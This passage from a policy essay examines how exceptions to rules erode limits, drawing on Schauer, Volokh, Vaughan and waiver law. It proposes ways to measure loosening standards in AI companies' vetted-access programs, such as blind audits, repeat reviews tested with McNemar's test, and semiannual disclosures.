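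*When the Rule Swallows the Exception* (Finkelstein, 2000) quotes Schauer's conclusion that officials who add an exception to a rule are "simply changing it". Schauer accepted that a rule can have exceptions settled in advance. But if officials may add one whenever the circumstances seem to favor it, they no longer have a rule. Schauer would depart from a rule only when following it would be absurd, because a rule that applies only when it serves its purpose adds nothing to the purpose itself.

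Finkelstein objects that this leaves no room for real exceptions. A doctor who runs past a "No entry" sign to treat a heart attack hasn't changed the rule, which still applies to everyone else. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* makes a similar point by citing an old legal maxim that people can infer a rule from the exceptions made to it. For example, a notice that allows parking on Sundays implies that drivers can't park there on other days.

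If Schauer is right, a count of exceptions will miss many changes to a limit, because officials can get the same result by redefining a word. Three of the cases fit this well, and none of them would appear in a list of waivers. A US agency can classify its software as not "high-impact", New Orleans police decided that asking Project NOLA to find someone was not a "use" of face recognition, and a footnote in the pathogen policy may exempt an experiment from the ban if its benefit is large enough.

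The customer lists of June 2026 come closest to what Schauer said could not be a rule. Because no criteria were published, an outsider could learn the rule only by seeing who was on the lists.

### Volokh: how one decision makes the next more likely

Schauer's argument doesn't explain why exceptions would spread. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) offers several explanations. Volokh defines a slippery slope as a case where a decision someone likes makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision that person opposes. This can happen even if there is a good distinction between the two decisions, because others may not care about it.

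In one of Volokh's invented examples, half the voters would support state vouchers for all private schools, which isn't enough to pass the plan. A plan limited to secular schools passes with 60%. Once it is in place, 60% want to include religious schools too, because some people who opposed all vouchers think excluding religious schools is even worse. The voters end up with a policy they would not have adopted at the start, although nobody has changed their mind.

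Volokh's article is mainly about legislators, voters and judges, but several of the mechanisms could work in an exception process:

- *Equality.* After a company approves large security firms, it has trouble explaining why an equally skilled small firm can't have the same access. OpenAI made a similar argument when it said it shouldn't decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.
- *Administration costs.* Officials drop checks that are slow or that second-guess other people's judgment. The FDA removed the doctor's statement that "my patient is opioid tolerant" after complaints that the program restricted clinical judgment.
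- *Lower costs.* Once a company has built a system for vetting applicants, it can add another tier cheaply.
- *Political power.* An exception creates users who will fight to keep or extend it. The Pentagon had much more reason to oppose Anthropic's remaining limits once it relied on Claude.
- *Tolerance of small changes.* People ignore a series of steps that each seem too minor to argue about.

Volokh also describes slippery slopes that lead to stricter rules. If people flout a mild restriction, voters may support a harsher one to make it work. This fits the isotretinoin case, where a mandatory registry replaced the stickers, and partly fits the pathogen ban.

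Because the mechanisms can push in either direction, almost any history would fit one of them. To test them fairly, a researcher would need to name the mechanism and predict the next step before it happens. For example, if administration costs are driving change at Anthropic, the first Red Team requirement the company relaxes should be the one that takes its reviewers longest to check. Volokh also wanted case studies where a slippery slope seemed likely but didn't occur. Anthropic's refusal to give up its last two limits for the Pentagon would be a good example.

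### Vaughan: departures that become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a seal in one of its boosters. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they judged a little more damage acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In 1985 a NASA manager placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for every flight that followed.

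In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed procedure and documented their reasons. They went wrong by comparing each flight with the previous one instead of with the original design, which did not allow for any damage. So good paperwork does not prevent this kind of drift unless someone occasionally compares current practice with the original standard.

If Vaughan's account applies to exception processes, limits should loosen fastest where approvals are frequent and harm is rare or hard to trace. AI access programs fit that description better than anything else in the table, but the companies publish no counts that could be used to test the prediction. Nobody can tell from the public record whether reviewers at either company have begun to treat weak evidence as normal.

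The fentanyl program is a partial counterexample, because the FDA never came to see years of unsafe prescribing as normal. The agency could check prescriptions against a precise definition of opioid tolerance, whereas a reviewer deciding whether a firm's evidence is "strong enough" has no such standard.

### Waivers as a way to keep a rule

Many lawyers think a rule that allows exceptions is better than a rigid one. In the 1960s a Chicago radio station, WAIT, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to broadcast at night on a frequency reserved for stations that served remote areas. WAIT proposed an antenna that would direct its signal away from those areas, but the FCC refused. In *WAIT Radio v. FCC*, Judge Leventhal (1969) sent the case back because the agency had not adequately explained its refusal. He wrote that an agency's freedom to govern by general rules is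 "intimately linked" to a "safety valve procedure" for special cases.

*In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) defends a more ambitious arrangement, "big waiver", in which Congress passes a detailed law and also lets an agency set aside major parts of it. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, contrasts this with "little waiver", which relieves one party in unusual circumstances. Most exceptions in the table are little waivers.

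Barron and Rakoff argue that legislators will be more willing to write specific rules if they know an agency can correct them. A specific rule also gives everyone a baseline. A court can more easily judge whether a replacement works as well as a stated rule than whether an agency has done something "effective". They also acknowledge the danger that Congress can take credit for a strict law it expects an agency to nullify.

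If they are right, limits that allow exceptions should last longer than limits that don't. Some evidence supports this. New Orleans' complete ban on face recognition lasted 19 months, and Google and OpenAI eventually dropped broad military prohibitions from their published rules, while Anthropic made exceptions for the government and kept its general usage policy for everyone else. But these are only a few cases, and rising crime or competition could explain the reversals just as well.

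Other cases suggest the opposite. Relaxed enforcement didn't keep the clozapine program going, though according to the FDA the program was no longer needed. Case-by-case review of pathogen research didn't prevent a ban.

Exceptions can also preserve a bad rule. The Cato Institute's *Dispensing Justice at DOE* summarizes a study by the legal scholar Peter Schuck of how US energy officials granted exceptions to oil rules in the 1970s. Special treatment for small refiners may have acted as a "perverse safety valve" because it relieved the pressure on Congress to adopt a more systematic policy. Gasoline allocations in 1979 were still based on what stations had bought in 1972. Officials left stations to apply for exceptions instead of properly updating the allocations, and the backlog rose from 926 cases in January to nearly 10,000 by September.

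Exceptions can also push an agency to revise the rule. The same energy office had no power to abolish a subsidy for Alaskan oil, so it ordered one company that benefited to pay $14 million into a special account. Schuck thought the order was partly meant to goad the department into changing the rule, which it did two months later.

An official who can grant relief can also ask for something in return. National Affairs' *Government by Waiver* warns that agencies sometimes grant relief only if a company gives up a legal protection. Anthropic's June 2026 promises to the Commerce Department, which also covered future models, raise a similar concern.

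So Barron and Rakoff's defense is most convincing when officials have to explain their decisions. In *Northeast Cellular Telephone Co., L.P. v. F.C.C.* (Mikva), a court rejected an FCC waiver because the agency had no rational policy for granting it. The waiver had excused the winner of a license lottery from proving its finances within 30 days. The FCC now publishes a test for waiving its wireless licensing rules, so an outsider can at least compare a decision with that test. One way to pass is to show that applying the rule would not serve its purpose and that a waiver would be in the public interest.

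### Why approval rates mislead

Expanded access lets seriously ill patients request a drug the FDA hasn't approved. The Government Accountability Office found that the FDA had allowed about 99% of nearly 5,800 requests over four years. That rate makes it look as if the FDA approves requests with little scrutiny.

But before the FDA sees a request, a doctor must be willing to apply and the manufacturer must agree to supply the drug, which the FDA can't order it to do. Suppose 1,000 patients ask about a drug. Doctors advise 500 of them against it, the manufacturer refuses another 300, and the FDA approves 198 of the remaining 200. The approval rate is 99%, but fewer than one in five of the patients who asked got permission. A strict agency whose standards everyone knows could also approve 99%, because few people would send it a weak case.

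The pathogen panel rejected one project in four, so by this measure it was much stricter than the FDA, but the figure leaves out research that never reached the panel.

The approval rate also depends on whether it counts applications or applicants. If Anthropic refuses a firm twice and approves it on the third try, the rate is a third for applications but 100% for applicants. The rate can also stay steady while the standard loosens, if the applicants are getting weaker.

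### Measures that say more

Saving old versions of the rules is the easiest way to measure erosion, and outsiders can do it without a company's cooperation. An earlier copy of Anthropic's program page has a section headed "Appeals" that the current page lacks. Participants could supply terms that are harder to find, since Anthropic lets them download their application and terms as a PDF. Old texts show when a written rule changed, but not whether reviewers followed it.

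A program should count approvals and users by tier and by permitted use, because approving a single researcher for malware analysis is very different from approving a firm with 75 people who write exploits. It should also count renewals separately. If 500 firms come up for renewal and all pass, reviewers may be renewing automatically, especially if some of those firms have lost the staff or contracts that qualified them.

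Exceptions can also get longer without becoming more common. If an agency grants 20 emergency waivers every year, but the length of each grows from a week to three months, the total time spent outside the rule rises about thirteenfold. A program should report the typical length of its exceptions and the share with no end date.

Blind audits test reviewers directly. An auditor submits fake applications with a known flaw, without telling the reviewers which ones are fake. In 2007, investigators from the Government Accountability Office invented a company and got a real federal license for radioactive materials within 28 days. An auditor could similarly apply for an exception as an invented security firm with a false client reference. Repeating the test every six months with equally serious flaws would show whether reviewers were catching fewer of them. Senior managers would need to agree in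 advance, and the auditor would have to give up any access immediately.

Measuring use outside the approval process requires records other than the approvals themselves. In New Orleans, these were police reports, emails and Facebook posts. An AI company could check how much of the misuse it detects comes from approved accounts, how much from stolen credentials, and how much from people who got past the filters without approval. The last two are leakage. If managers know about the leakage and could stop it but choose to let it continue, it begins to become erosion.

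### Reviewing old files again

The most direct way to find out whether a standard has changed is to give old applications to new reviewers. Suppose a company picks 200 applications from its first year, of which it approved 120 and refused 80. It removes the names, dates and original decisions, and mixes the files into the ordinary queue so that the reviewers don't know they are being tested. The new reviewers approve 150, which is 30 more than the company approved originally.

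| | Approved now | Refused now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved at first | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Refused at first | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The new reviewers reversed 42 decisions, of which 36 were refusals and 6 were approvals. Reviewers always disagree to some extent, even when they apply the same standard, but if the standard hadn't moved, one would expect about 21 reversals in each direction.

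McNemar's test measures how surprising that imbalance is. It ignores the 158 files on which both sets of reviewers agreed, and divides the square of the difference between the two kinds of reversal by their sum:

(36 − 6)² / (36 + 6) = 900 / 42 ≈ 21.4

If the standard had not changed, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and would be 21.4 or more less than once in 200,000 tests. The standard has probably loosened. The approval rate on the same files rose from 60% to 75%, and allowing for chance, the true rise is probably between 9 and 21 percentage points.

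The sample has to include refusals. If the company had rechecked only its 120 approvals, it would have found 6 that its current reviewers would refuse but no past refusals that they would now approve, and it might have concluded that its standard had become stricter.

The test also assumes that the new reviewers are typical. If one unusually generous person handles most of the files, the result may reflect that person's habits. Several reviewers should therefore decide each file by majority vote. The files must also be complete, because the first reviewers may have refused an applicant after a phone call that nobody wrote down.

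Even a well-run test with this result would not prove erosion. The risk may have fallen, perhaps because free models can now do everything these applicants asked for, or because better monitoring lets the company stop misuse sooner. Reviewers could then reasonably approve requests that were too dangerous a year earlier. The company may also have openly relaxed its criteria and given reasons, which would be a revision. Or the first reviewers may have been too strict, and their successors may be applying the original rule correctly.

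A second round could separate some of these explanations. The company would give one group of reviewers the old written criteria and a similar group the current ones. If the first group approves about 120 files and the second about 150, the change in wording explains the difference, and the archived rules should show whether the company announced the new wording. If both groups approve about 150, reviewers now read the old criteria more generously. That would be much stronger evidence of erosion, unless a recorded decision explained the new reading or the company could show that the early refusals were mistakes.

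### What a program would need to publish

Outsiders don't need to see individual applications to run most of these tests. A program could publish the following every six months:

- each version of its rules, with the date and the reason for every change
- the number of applicants, applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawn applications in each tier, with the main grounds for refusal
- the number of approved users, the length of their permissions, and how many renewals it granted and refused
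- every kind of exception it made to its own criteria, with the reason
- revocations and confirmed misuse, separating approved users from stolen access
- the results of blind audits and repeat reviews, including how it chose the files

Anyone can calculate McNemar's test for the repeat review from the four numbers inside the table, which contain no information about any particular applicant. The company would also need to state whether reviewers used the old or current criteria, because the result is hard to interpret otherwise.

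Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. Thieves could use a list of approved security firms to choose whose credentials to steal. Exact descriptions of the monitoring would help people avoid it, and criminals could copy a false application that got through if they knew its details. A company can publish the number of flawed applications its reviewers missed and keep the details private until it has fixed the problem.

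Privacy also limits what the program can publish. A penetration tester's file may name clients and describe weaknesses in their systems. Refused applicants may not want anyone to know they applied, particularly if the refusal was a mistake. If a tier has three members and only one works on interbank transfers, even a count of misuse in that field would identify that member. The program could combine small groups, report small counts as "fewer than 10", or delay publication until an investigation is over.

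Some facts can't safely be made public, such as intelligence about an applicant's links to a foreign military. An independent auditor with the right clearance could read the files that contain them and publish how many decisions followed the written criteria. The auditor should choose which files to check, because a company that picks its own sample can leave out the approvals that are hardest to defend.
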